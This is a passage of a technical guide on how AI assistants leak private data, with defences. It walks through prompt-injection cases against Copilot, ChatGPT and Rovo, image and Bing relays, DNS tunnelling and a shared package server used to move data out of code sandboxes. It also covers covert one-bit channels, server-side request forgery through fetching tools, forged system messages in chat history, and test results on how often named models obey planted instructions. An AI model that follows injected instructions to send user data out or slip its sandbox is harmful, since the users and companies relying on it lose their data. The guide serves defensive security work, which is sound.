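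Copilot's content security policy still blocked images from unknown domains, but it allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, which its servers fetch for the comparison. The image in Copilot's answer called this feature with an address on the attacker's server that had the email's title in its path. When the browser requested the image from Bing, Bing's servers requested that address, which sent the title to the attacker. As with Teams, the failed controls were Copilot's allowlist and the permitted service's handling of outside addresses, both of which are application security matters.

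The published demonstration stole the subject line of one email. Subject lines can be valuable because some services put login codes in them. The link also let the attacker choose when to attack, which matters for codes that expire within minutes. Varonis says the same method could reach calendar entries and indexed files, because Copilot could search anything the victim was allowed to read.

| Part of the chain | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Who would normally own the failed control |
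|---|---|---|---|
| Getting instructions to the model | An email got past the injection classifier | A link supplied a prompt, and the page ran it | AI security for the classifier; application security for the link |
| Reaching private data | An outsider's email was combined with internal files | The prompt ran with the victim's full search access | Both |
| Getting an image into the page | The filter missed one way of writing links and images | Cleaning began after the browser had loaded the image | Application security |
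| Passing the image allowlist | Teams fetched the attacker's address | Bing fetched the attacker's address | Application security for Copilot and for the permitted service |
| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Click one link | |

Neither attack would have worked as described if Microsoft had closed its relay or cleaned the answer correctly, and neither fix requires changing the model. According to Varonis, the SearchLeak attacker could not have put HTML into the answer without the injected prompt, and so could not have exploited the older flaws.

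Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical in its own system, but gave it 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* found no reports of active exploitation, and advised administrators to look for Copilot links with unusual search terms and for abnormal connections to Bing's image service.

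Varonis reported another Copilot leak, called CoSnitch, in August 2026. It again used malicious web addresses, this time together with false entries planted in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft has fixed that flaw as well.

### The flaw in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

To limit outbound requests, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode turns off image retrieval, restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, and disables agent mode and deep research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the design because its limits are deterministic and no AI system evaluates them, so an attacker cannot manipulate a model into lifting them.

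The security company Check Point found a way to get data out of ChatGPT through its preview of generated HTML. ChatGPT ran each preview in nested sandboxed frames, which were supposed to keep the preview away from the application's data and stop it from contacting outside servers without the user's consent. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how popup windows defeated this sandboxing.

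ChatGPT intercepted the function that a page normally uses to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed popups to open without the sandbox's restrictions. A page in the preview could create another frame inside itself, and that frame had its own, unmodified copy of the function. A window opened with that copy was free of both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode, and the page could send data out by including it in the address the window requested.

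An attacker could deliver the malicious page through a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a custom version of ChatGPT. In the desktop application, the attack could steal chat messages without the victim clicking anything. The popup could also show a fake update that installed malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and the details appeared in November.

Intercepting the function was a weak control because the interception ran inside a page that the attacker could change. The browser itself enforces the sandbox's permissions, so removing the popup permission would have stopped the new frame from opening popups too. An application security reviewer could find the permission by reading the frame's settings.

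A week before this disclosure, Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in the same preview component. An attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation containing a malicious page and send someone the link. If the victim clicked the preview once, the attacker's code ran as part of the ChatGPT website. It then had access to the victim's logged-in session and could take over the account. Even if Lockdown Mode had blocked every outgoing request from the model's tools, both flaws would have remained.

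OpenAI had warned that Lockdown Mode could not guarantee protection, partly because of "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", and the HTML preview fits that description. Users also lose many features in this mode, which OpenAI intends for people at higher risk. OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT already had protections against data theft through web addresses. Willison infers from the existence of a stricter mode that the default settings are not robust against a determined attacker.

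### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the group that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a follow-up one year later. Each began with an email the victim did not have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions. Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the three attacks, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

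One attack (CVE-2026-124115) put private data in an image address and used Bing as a relay. It took the same kind of route as SearchLeak but required no click. Bing was already among the permitted image hosts when Aim Labs published Copilot's list in June 2025. A year later, Varonis showed that Bing could act as a relay, and Cato AI Labs used it again after Microsoft fixed SearchLeak. Microsoft may have missed a variation of the same feature, or the researchers may have found a different feature. Either way, fixing one relay did not make the permitted domain safe.

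Another attack (CVE-2026-124132) leaked data without a browser. Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in its address, and saved it in the company's storage. Microsoft's servers then requested the address while processing the file in the background. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the requests came one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. A content security policy on the chat page could not have prevented the leak, and a tester who stopped watching when the answer appeared would have missed it.

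The third attack (CVE-2026-78501) sent data out from the server side, directly from the sandbox where Copilot runs code. Microsoft fixed that flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the Bing flaw on 15 November. Cato AI Labs had reported all three between 29 July and 20 August, so the Bing flaw remained usable for at least 87 days after the report.

Cato AI Labs knew of no affected customers, and customers don't need to do anything to get Microsoft's fixes. The group concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Its parent company and Varonis both sell protection for AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to these flaws, but Microsoft confirmed the problems by fixing them. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. If attackers do the same, developers can't rely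 on a relay or a gap in a filter being tedious to find.

### Controls and their weaknesses

The simplest control is not to display remote images. If workers at the fictional shop need to see pictures of products, the model can output a product number, and the application can check that the product exists and insert the picture from the shop's own catalogue. The model then doesn't write the image address, so it can't put a customer's name in it.

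This protection can fail if the application removes images but leaves other HTML that loads automatically, such as style sheets, fonts or video. Developers should therefore permit a short list of harmless elements and remove everything else. The protection can also fail if the worker pastes the answer into an email or the assistant saves it as a document, because a different program will then process the links and images. The file attack in ReLeak shows that this can happen when nobody is looking at the document.

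Companies that need remote images can use an image proxy, a server that fetches pictures for the browser. Reddy and Gujral list a proxy and a strict content security policy among the measures that would block a direct image request. But a proxy that fetches any address it receives still delivers the stolen data to the attacker's server, much as Teams and Bing did, although it hides the worker's network address. To prevent this, the proxy has to reject addresses that the model composed.

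One defense is for the page to fetch only image addresses that were already in the material the model read. An attacker can sometimes get around this rule by planting a page with a separate image address for each letter of the alphabet. The model then spells out a secret by displaying the matching images in order. The rule allows each request because the address already existed, but the sequence of requests reveals the secret. It is safer to fetch only images that the company's own staff or software approved before the conversation began.

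Cleaning the answer can remove links and images that get past other controls, provided the application first parses the Markdown, converting the text into a structure of headings, links, images and other elements. It can then remove every forbidden link and image, whichever notation the model used. EchoLeak succeeded partly because Microsoft's filter checked the text for one notation while the page rendered several. Filtering the parsed structure avoids this, as long as the page displays that same structure and doesn't parse the text again.

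The cleaning also has to finish before the browser receives anything it might load. Varonis recommends cleaning at the moment of display, because SearchLeak exploited a cleaning step that ran afterwards. An application that shows answers as the model writes them can hold back each link or image until it is complete and has passed the check. A browser can start loading an image as soon as code creates the element, even before it appears on the page. Parsing the HTML on a server, or in a browser document that cannot load anything, prevents this early request.

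The application can show a link's full destination before the user opens it. A support worker might then notice that a link labelled "returns policy" leads to an unfamiliar domain. But people who see such warnings all day will click through some of them, and the model can encode the stolen text to look like the random characters found in many legitimate addresses. SearchLeak's link would have passed a quick inspection because it pointed to a real Microsoft domain. Showing the destination also does nothing against images or chat previews, which need no click. Removing outside links altogether is more dependable for a tool that handles sensitive records.

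A short image allowlist limits the damage when cleaning fails, but a reviewer has to audit each entry. The reviewer should check whether the permitted host can fetch an address that appears in a request, as Teams and Bing could. Varonis also recommends this check. The reviewer should also ask whether outsiders can publish content on the host or read its request logs, because an attacker would then not need a relay. Wildcards make both questions harder to answer, because one entry may cover hundreds of services or many customers' sites.

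The shop could put its product pictures on a host that only serves stored files, and permit only that host. The policy can also specify a folder, but browsers ignore the folder when they check a redirect, so the host must not redirect requests. The audit needs repeating when a permitted service gains new features, because a host that only stored pictures last year may now generate previews of outside pages.

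## How does data leave through the server, its tools and its code sandbox?

An AI feature can also send requests from the company's server, from a tool or from a sandbox that runs the model's code. A content security policy doesn't cover those requests, and the user may see no sign of them.

### Server-side request forgery

Companies usually keep databases, administrative pages and monitoring tools on an internal network that outsiders cannot reach. Some of these services don't require a password, because their developers assumed that only trusted machines could connect. The application's server is often one of those machines. In a server-side request forgery (SSRF) attack, the attacker makes the server send a request to an internal service, either to read the response or to change something.

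In an ordinary application, the attacker might type the internal address into a form that imports a picture from the web. In an AI feature, an injected prompt gets the model to call a fetching tool with that address. The server makes the request from inside the network and returns the response to the model, which can repeat it in its answer.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application called TicketOracle, in which an assistant answers questions about concerts. Its only tool takes a web address, requests it and returns the response. The tool is meant to fetch event listings, but the code doesn't restrict it to them. The same machine also runs an administrative service that accepts connections only from that machine, so the tool can connect to it but a remote visitor can't.

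An attacker can type instructions into the chat or plant them in a concert review, which the assistant reads when another visitor asks about the concert. The assistant might then fetch the list of users and include their phone numbers in its answer. Some administrative addresses delete a user when anything requests them, so the attack can do damage even if the response is empty. The attacker can also have the assistant try different ports, the numbered connection points on a machine, and can use its replies to work out which services are running.

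On a cloud server, attackers often target the metadata service, an internal address where software on the server can get temporary credentials for the cloud account. An attacker with these credentials may be able to read the company's stored files without using the assistant again.

If a tool accepts any address, an attacker can use it to bring private data to the model through requests to internal addresses, and to send private data out through requests to outside addresses. A filter that blocks only internal addresses does not stop the outside requests.

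TicketOracle also has a stricter version, in which the model's instructions list the permitted addresses and tell it to refuse all others. This is a probabilistic control, because the model may not follow its instructions. The researchers try to defeat it with a planted review that announces a fake policy change. If the fetching code checked each address against the same list, the fake announcement would have no effect.

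### Tool calls as exits

Tools other than email can also send data out. Microsoft gives the example of an application that can write to public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The model could put private data in a file there, where anyone, including the attacker, could read it.

An attacker can also receive stolen data through a support ticket they filed. Willison (2025) discusses an attack on a server that lets AI assistants use products from Atlassian, the maker of the ticketing system Jira. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. An outsider files a ticket containing instructions, and an employee asks an assistant to handle it. The assistant follows the instructions with internal privileges and posts private data in a reply that the outsider can read. Willison notes that this one server provided all three parts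 of the lethal trifecta. Monitoring for unfamiliar destinations would not catch the theft, because the tool is supposed to reply to tickets.

A web page's address can carry private data, just as an image's can, so a tool that fetches pages can leak that data. This risk is easier to overlook because developers think of these tools as tools for reading. If the request comes from the AI vendor's servers, as it may, it leaves no record in the victim's browser or office network.

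BeyondMachines describes a ChatGPT attack called ZombieAgent that starts with a malicious email in the victim's inbox. When the victim asks for a summary of unread messages, ChatGPT reads the instructions hidden in that email, looks for passwords in other emails and sends them out one character at a time. The data leaves through OpenAI's servers before the victim sees anything.

### One bit at a time

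A covert channel of the kind Microsoft describes can leak data even if a tool's messages contain nothing private. Suppose the shop's assistant can mark a ticket as urgent, and customers can see the mark on their own tickets. An attacker could use hidden instructions to make the model add the mark only if another specific customer has ordered in the past month. The attacker then checks the ticket to learn whether that customer ordered, which is one bit of information.

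Each reliable answer can halve the remaining possibilities. Twenty answers can distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, possibilities, enough to identify any six-digit login code. The attacker could file twenty tickets and use each to ask about a different bit of the code. If the tool instead assigned tickets to one of eight visible categories, each call would carry three bits and seven tickets would be enough. Models make mistakes on such tasks, so a real attacker would probably need repeated attempts, and the code might expire first. An attacker could steal a password or a medical diagnosis this way, but the channel is too slow for stealing documents.

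A filter that searches outgoing messages for private data won't find this leak. The shop could hide the urgent mark from customers or limit how many tickets one person can file, but the attacker might find another visible effect, such as how quickly a reply arrives. Restricting the order lookup to the customer who filed the ticket is more reliable, because the model then can't look up another customer's secret.

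### Command injection in a tool server

The command-injection flaw that Snyk Labs found in a tool server for Amazon's cloud (CVE-2025-5277) involved separate failures by the model and the server. The server, aws-mcp-server, has a tool that runs commands for managing a company's cloud account. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack with four steps:

1. The attacker hides an instruction in a shared code file, telling the model to add an extra command whenever it uses the cloud tool.
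2. A developer refers a coding assistant to that file and asks it to list the company's storage folders.
3. The model writes a tool call that contains the correct cloud command followed by the attacker's command.
4. The server passes the whole text to the operating system, which runs both commands.

The model failed at step 3 by following an instruction from a file and putting the attacker's text in the tool call, but it didn't run anything. The server failed at step 4 by passing on text in which certain punctuation starts a new command. That flaw existed whether or not a model was connected, and anyone able to send the server a request could have exploited it. A model that ignored the hidden instruction would have stopped this attack but left the server vulnerable to others.

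Developers can prevent this kind of flaw if the server starts the cloud program directly and passes it a list of arguments, so that the operating system never interprets the punctuation. An attacker could still inject a legitimate cloud command, such as one that copies files to storage the attacker controls, and a correctly written server would run it if its credentials allowed the copy. The reviewer therefore has to check those credentials' permissions as well as the code that runs the command.

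### Sandboxes without internet access

Some AI products let the model write and run code in a sandbox that cannot connect to the internet. In 2026, Check Point twice showed how data could leave ChatGPT's sandbox anyway.

Check Point Research published the first report, *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, in March 2026. VPN Central's *ChatGPT flaw allowed silent data exfiltration* notes that OpenAI's documentation said the sandbox could not make direct outbound requests. But code in the sandbox could still look up domain names through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. A lookup passes from server to server until it reaches the one responsible for the domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server and record every name it receives.

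Code in the sandbox could therefore add a piece of a private file to the front of the attacker's domain name and look up the combined name. This technique, called DNS tunnelling, delivered the data without the sandbox connecting to the attacker's website. Replies can carry data in the other direction, and Check Point says an attacker could have used the channel to run commands in the sandbox remotely. One malicious prompt was enough to start the leak. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Check Point it had already found the problem itself, and that OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February.

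In September, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, about a route that did not need DNS. ChatGPT runs each account's code in a separate container, a kind of sandbox, and containers belonging to different accounts cannot connect to each other. Containers sometimes need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them download these without internet access, from an internal server running a product called Artifactory.

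All the containers used the same package server, Artifactory. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that Artifactory lets users attach text or binary data, called properties, to a stored item. Any container could add properties that any other container could read. The researchers wrote a property from one account and read it from another moments later. They split larger data into several properties and reassembled it at the other end.

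The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker left a task in a property on the package server.
2. The attacker got a prompt into the victim's session, for example through a shared conversation. It told ChatGPT to check the property during its next ordinary reply.
3. ChatGPT read the task and carried it out with the victim's permissions. In the demonstration, it retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account.
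4. ChatGPT wrote the result to the package server, and the attacker's own session collected it.

This happened while ChatGPT was answering one ordinary question. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only visible sign was a label beside the answer, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the data. OpenAI confirmed it had taken the package server out of service. Check Point says the same shared service played a part in the later compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

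The stolen data went from the victim's container to an internal server and then to the attacker's container. Neither container connected to the internet, so a firewall between them and the internet would not have stopped the theft. Two sandboxes are isolated only if there is nowhere that one can write and the other can read. A reviewer therefore needs a list of every service the sandbox can reach, including those that exist only to support it, and has to check who else can reach each service and what they can leave there. Caches, logs and temporary files can also carry data between sandboxes.

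Making the package server read-only for containers would have closed this channel, but data might still leave through the server in other ways. Some package servers request any package they don't have from a public registry. Code in the sandbox could then request a nonexistent package with private data in its name, and the server would pass that name to the registry.

Microsoft 365 Copilot's network-isolated sandbox has also failed, as ChatGPT's did. Rubrik Zero Labs used a malicious document to run code in Copilot's sandbox, escape from it and take remote control of the assistant's prompts.

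### Two reports on Atlassian's Rovo

Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, can search a company's Jira tickets, its internal Confluence wiki, and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. In August 2026, two security companies published separate ways to make it send this data to an outsider.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the attacker's web address, and opens it with a tool for reading web pages. The tool doesn't check whether the model composed the address itself. Anyone who reopens the chat later sees only sensible suggestions about the tickets.

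The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. According to PromptArmor, the setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but did not remove its tool for opening search results. The Hacker News (2026) points out that Atlassian's page about the setting doesn't specify whether it covers addresses that Rovo composes and opens itself, and cautions that only PromptArmor has reported this bypass. A reviewer can test such a setting by turning web search off and asking the assistant to open an address on a server the reviewer controls.

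Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack that, like SearchLeak, began with a link containing a complete prompt. Rovo ran the prompt when a logged-in user clicked the link. The attacker didn't need to know the victim's organisation, because Atlassian filled that in automatically. Varonis identified Rovo's ResearchAgent, which can browse websites over several steps, as a way to send data out.

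*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, a report on Bugcrowd, where companies receive vulnerability reports, describes a simpler way to get data out. The reporter, loacker, asked Rovo to look at an image whose address contained the stolen data. The demonstration took a private API key, a password that one program uses to access another, from a Confluence page.

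| | PromptArmor's attack | RovoBlast |
|---|---|---|
| How instructions got in | A file the user uploaded | A link the user clicked |
| How data got out | A tool for opening web addresses | An image request or a browsing agent |
| Reported to Atlassian | 23 May 2026 | 4 November 2025 |
| Status in August 2026 | Unfixed when published on 5 August | Fixed on 8 July |

The two companies made their discoveries independently. Atlassian fixed RovoBlast on its own servers, so the links no longer insert a prompt and run it automatically. This closed one way to get a prompt into Rovo, but neither report establishes whether Atlassian also changed how data gets out. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks after the fix. It received a case number from Atlassian in May but says Atlassian did not answer its later messages. By 8 August, The Hacker News had found no update to PromptArmor's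 report.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim uploads the attacker's file, although PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News says more narrowly that Rovo sends the data without asking for separate approval. PromptArmor says instructions in a support ticket would also work, and then the victim would not have to handle anything from the attacker directly.

Neither attack gave Rovo access to anything the victim couldn't already read, so Atlassian's permission checks worked as designed. However, Rovo can connect to more than 50 services, and one employee may be able to read a great deal. Varonis advises customers to disconnect services they don't need, keep legal and personnel records out of Rovo's reach, and turn off browsing agents they don't use. Administrators also have to check what each setting covers, because blocking Rovo in one Jira product leaves its chat available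 through any others on the same site.

A third report on Rovo, OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (September 2026), alleged that a researcher reached sessions belonging to other users and other companies and ran code in them. The report is a machine-generated summary of one researcher's post and lists no confirmed fix.

### Controls on addresses and network traffic

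The application can build web addresses itself instead of letting the model write them. TicketOracle's tool, for example, could accept an event number, and the code would check that it contained only digits and insert it into a fixed address on the company's event service. The model could still choose the wrong event, but it could not contact an administrative page or the attacker's website.

This doesn't work for a tool that has to open arbitrary web pages. Such a tool could instead open only addresses that the user typed or a search service returned, and refuse any the model had changed. This would have blocked the attack PromptArmor described. An attacker could still encode a secret in the order of requests, as with images, but limiting the number of pages per task would slow this down.

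To prevent SSRF, the tool also has to refuse internal addresses. It must check the IP address it actually connects to, because a harmless-looking domain name can point to an internal machine, and an attacker who controls the domain can change where it points between the check and the request. An outside page can also redirect the tool to an internal address, so the tool has to repeat the check for every redirect.

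A second limit is to have the network block all outbound traffic from the server or sandbox except to an allowlist of destinations. This works even if an attacker controls the code in the sandbox, provided that the code cannot change the network's rules. The limit has to cover name lookups too, because a lookup can itself carry data out, which is called DNS tunnelling. One approach is to send all permitted traffic through a proxy that looks up names for the sandbox. The proxy has to check each name against the allowlist before looking it up.

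Data can still leave through a permitted destination. The attacks on Copilot used Bing and Teams as relays. Similarly, if the company and the attacker use the same cloud storage provider, a rule that permits the provider's domain permits uploads to either account. The rule has to name the company's own storage, or the proxy has to check which account each upload uses.

AI Engineer, a conference for developers, suggests asking before choosing a sandbox whether code inside it can read secrets, make network requests, read files outside its workspace, see other customers' data, or use unlimited computing resources. The sandbox in the Check Point case would have passed a simple test of internet access but failed one for access to other customers' data. A tester can check the separation between customers by running code from two accounts and trying to pass a message between them.

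### Controls on credentials and tools

Narrow credentials limit what a model hijacked by prompt injection can do with a tool. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can also change live systems. Read-only access prevents damage, but an attacker can still steal data. To limit theft, the credentials also have to restrict which records the agent can read, ideally to those needed for the current task.

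Short-lived credentials help if an attacker steals them, for example from a cloud metadata service, because they soon expire. But they don't help when the attacker gets the model to misuse a tool during a live session, as in the Rovo attacks, because the application supplies valid credentials for each request. Code written by the model should not be able to read credentials. A service outside the sandbox can add them to each approved request.

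Developers can also separate reading from sending. At the fictional shop, a model session without email or web tools could read the ticket and the customer's orders and write a draft. Ordinary code would then take the recipient from the customer's account and send the draft once the worker approved it. The worker needs to see the recipient and the exact text, including any links, but may come to approve drafts without checking them, as people click through link warnings. Microsoft separates the steps similarly in Outlook, where Copilot writes a draft but the user has to send it.

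Putting the two kinds of tool on different servers does not separate them if the same model session can call both. The labels can also mislead, since the tool that sent Rovo's data out was meant for reading web pages. A reviewer should count a tool as a sender if anyone outside the company can observe its use.

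## How does data leak through ordinary faults in access control and APIs?

The attackers in the Copilot, ChatGPT and Rovo cases had to find a way to smuggle data out. Attackers don't need to do this if the application gives the data to anyone who asks, either in the assistant's answer or through the API behind it. An API is the set of requests that a server accepts from other programs, including the web page in a user's browser. The model plays little or no part in such leaks.

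### Documents with the wrong permissions

A RAG system often searches a copy of the company's documents instead of the originals. A scheduled job copies their text into an index, and it has to copy their permissions too. NVIDIA's red team commonly sees this fail in three ways.

Sometimes the permissions are wrong at the source. Suppose someone at the fictional shop saved a salary list in a wiki space that all staff can open, and nobody noticed because they had no reason to look there. Once the job has copied the wiki, a support worker who asks how pay rises work may see colleagues' salaries in the answer. The assistant followed the permissions it was given, so the shop has to fix the problem in the wiki.

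In other cases the source's permissions are correct, but the indexing job's token (the credential it presents in place of a password) lets it read too much. The job has to read everything that any employee might ask about, so a company may give it access to the whole wiki. If the index then stores the text without a list of who may read it, every employee can search everything the job can read. The index should store that list with each passage, and the search should drop passages the employee may not read before the model receives them.

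The third fault is delay. Suppose the shop's job runs every six hours:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:50 | A manager saves a list of planned redundancies in a folder that all staff can read |
| 12:00 | The job copies the list and its permissions into the index |
| 12:10 | The manager notices the mistake and restricts the folder to the personnel department |
| 15:00 | A support worker asks whether any changes are coming. The index still shows the list as open to all staff, so the answer includes names from it |
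| 18:00 | The job runs again and corrects the permissions |

The original was open for 20 minutes, but the assistant could reveal it for another 5 hours and 50 minutes after the manager fixed the mistake. If changes happen at random times, a six-hour schedule leaves an average gap of three hours. The gap can last much longer if the job copies only documents whose text has changed, because a new permission doesn't change the text. The 15:00 answer also stays in the worker's chat history after the index is corrected.

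To close the gap, when a user asks a question, the application can check with the original system whether that user may open each document it is about to use. The delay is small because the check covers only the few passages the search selected.

### Lookups that never check who is asking

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite the case of the shop chatbot that gave out other customers' details. The chatbot had a similar fault in its order lookup, which never checked who was asking. A visitor could ask about several orders in one message.

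Each order number consisted of a fixed prefix and six digits, which allows a million combinations, and the application did not limit how fast anyone could send messages. At one message per second, an attacker could try every number in under 12 days with one number per message, or in about 28 hours with ten.

Adding a rule to the model's instructions, such as "reveal an order only to the customer who placed it", is not a reliable fix. The model can judge whether the visitor is that customer only from the conversation, and the visitor wrote half of it. Rules that depend on wording are also easy to sidestep. The visitor in this case asked for a "digital address", which a rule against giving out email addresses might not cover.

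Models also follow such rules unevenly. In the TicketOracle tests, a planted review got Llama 3.3 to fetch a forbidden address in six of ten attempts. After the researchers added a list of permitted addresses to the model's instructions, the attack succeeded in all ten. Adding the list reduced successful attacks on gpt-oss-120b from five to none, and the attack failed against the other five models with or without the list. Even a model that always followed the rules would not protect the data if an attacker could send requests to the lookup directly.

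The fix is to search only among the current customer's orders, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call object-level authorisation. The customer's identity has to come from the login session, not from the model's tool call, because an attacker can influence anything the model writes.

Many shops also sell to guests, who have no login to check. In 2026, GitHub Security Lab found an access control fault in Spree, a platform for online shops, that involved no AI. Spree's code approved every request for an order with no account attached, so anyone with a guest's order number could view the order. Each order also had a separate secret token, but the page did not require it.

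A link containing such a token, sent to the customer by email, is reasonable proof of ownership, but the email address alone is not, because too many people know it. Tenable (2026) reported that Yuma AI's chatbot, which several online shops use, revealed purchases and shipping addresses to anyone who supplied a customer's email address or an order number. The advisory lists no known fix.

### Chat history that the user can edit

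A language model does not remember a conversation between requests, so the application has to supply the earlier messages each time. Some applications keep the history in the browser, which sends it back with every new message. The developers then don't have to store it, but users control their own browsers and can change the earlier messages.

*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes how Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, tested a bank's chatbot before its release. The testers soon found an exposed API endpoint, an address where the server accepts requests. It was vulnerable to SQL injection, which they used to take remote control of the database server without needing to deceive the model.

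The testers then intercepted the chat history on its way back to the server. It was in JSON, an editable text format, and they added messages labelled as coming from the system, a role that developers use for their own instructions. The model followed the forged messages instead of its original instructions, which let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts. The account function evidently relied on the model to decide which changes to allow. If it had checked each change against the logged-in customer's rights, the unauthorised changes would have failed even if the forged messages had misled the model.

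Users can often edit the conversation history of chatbots on smaller websites. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made chatbots that website owners can install. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 websites, accepted conversation history from the browser without checking it, and seven of those eight accepted forged system messages.

Kaya and colleagues tried to obtain the hidden instructions of 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Simply asking worked 1 percent of the time. A forged system message worked 56 percent of the time, and a forged assistant message worked 55 percent of the time. None of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in site owners' dashboards. The maker of the most popular plugin fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The second most popular plugin began to log a warning but remained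 vulnerable.

Daniels and Muneer recommend signing the history with an HMAC, a short code that the server calculates from a message and a secret key. The server sends the code to the browser with the message. When the history comes back, the server recalculates every code and rejects the conversation if one doesn't match. A user who changes the text can't produce the matching code without the key. Daniels and Muneer also recommend that the server discard any system message that arrives from the browser.

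A chatbot's server has to check the whole conversation history. *Eurostar AI vulnerability* (Donald, 2025) describes a flaw in the chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. A filter examined each new message and the server signed those that passed, but the server verified only the latest signature. Donald left the latest message empty, which passed the filter, and put the real request in an earlier one.

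This revealed the model's name and hidden instructions, and let Donald insert HTML into the chat window. It did not reveal other customers' data. Eurostar has fixed the flaws and says customer data was never at risk, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*.

A signature over the text alone is also too weak, because a user could copy a signed message from one conversation into another. Donald recommends that the signature cover the filter's verdict, the text, the message's ID and the conversation's ID. It should also cover the role, or a user could relabel their own message as the assistant's. If each signature also covers the previous one, nobody can remove a message from the middle undetected. A user could still cut off the last few messages and continue from an earlier point, unless the server records how far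 the conversation has got.

Signing proves that the history is genuine, but genuine messages can contain attacks. The server will sign malicious instructions that a user types and tool results that contain injected prompts.

How much signing helps depends partly on the model. In a simulated shop chatbot, Kaya and colleagues tried to make the model post a malicious link to a company-wide chat channel. Claude Sonnet 4 did so every time when the instructions came in a forged assistant message, and never when they came in an ordinary user message. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so every time in both cases, so signing would not have prevented the attack. Both models date from 2025.

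Keeping the history on the server avoids most of this, because the browser then sends only the new message and the conversation's ID. But the server has to check that the conversation belongs to that user. Otherwise, anyone who can guess or obtain an ID may be able to read or continue someone else's chat. Eurostar's server accepted invented IDs such as "1". Donald did not try to reach other people's conversations, because Eurostar's rules for researchers did not permit it.

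### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It connects to a company's other services, such as the customer database Salesforce, to pass on the information it collects. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the OAuth tokens for those connections. In the 2025 breach that Van Tuyl cites, attackers stole these tokens, and several of the companies involved have published accounts of the theft.

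Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Mandiant, which investigated, found that they had searched for secrets and copied some. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for Drift customers' integrations. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account or why it stored the tokens in that environment.

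According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would let them break in elsewhere. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. The attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce because they had valid tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

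One victim was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the theft and found that the attackers studied its Salesforce account for several days, then exported the text of its support cases on 17 August in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. They then deleted the export job, but other logs remained.

Customers sometimes paste keys and passwords into support tickets. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, although it saw no suspicious use of them. It estimates that the attackers hit hundreds of organisations.

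The useful controls apply to the chatbot's credentials, and none of these accounts mentions a prompt. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of network addresses. A customer that accepted the token only from those addresses would have blocked the logins Cloudflare recorded. Cloudflare recommends such restrictions, along with minimal access for each outside tool and alerts for large exports. A reviewer might also ask why a contact form needs permission to read every past support case.

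### Exposed chats and logs

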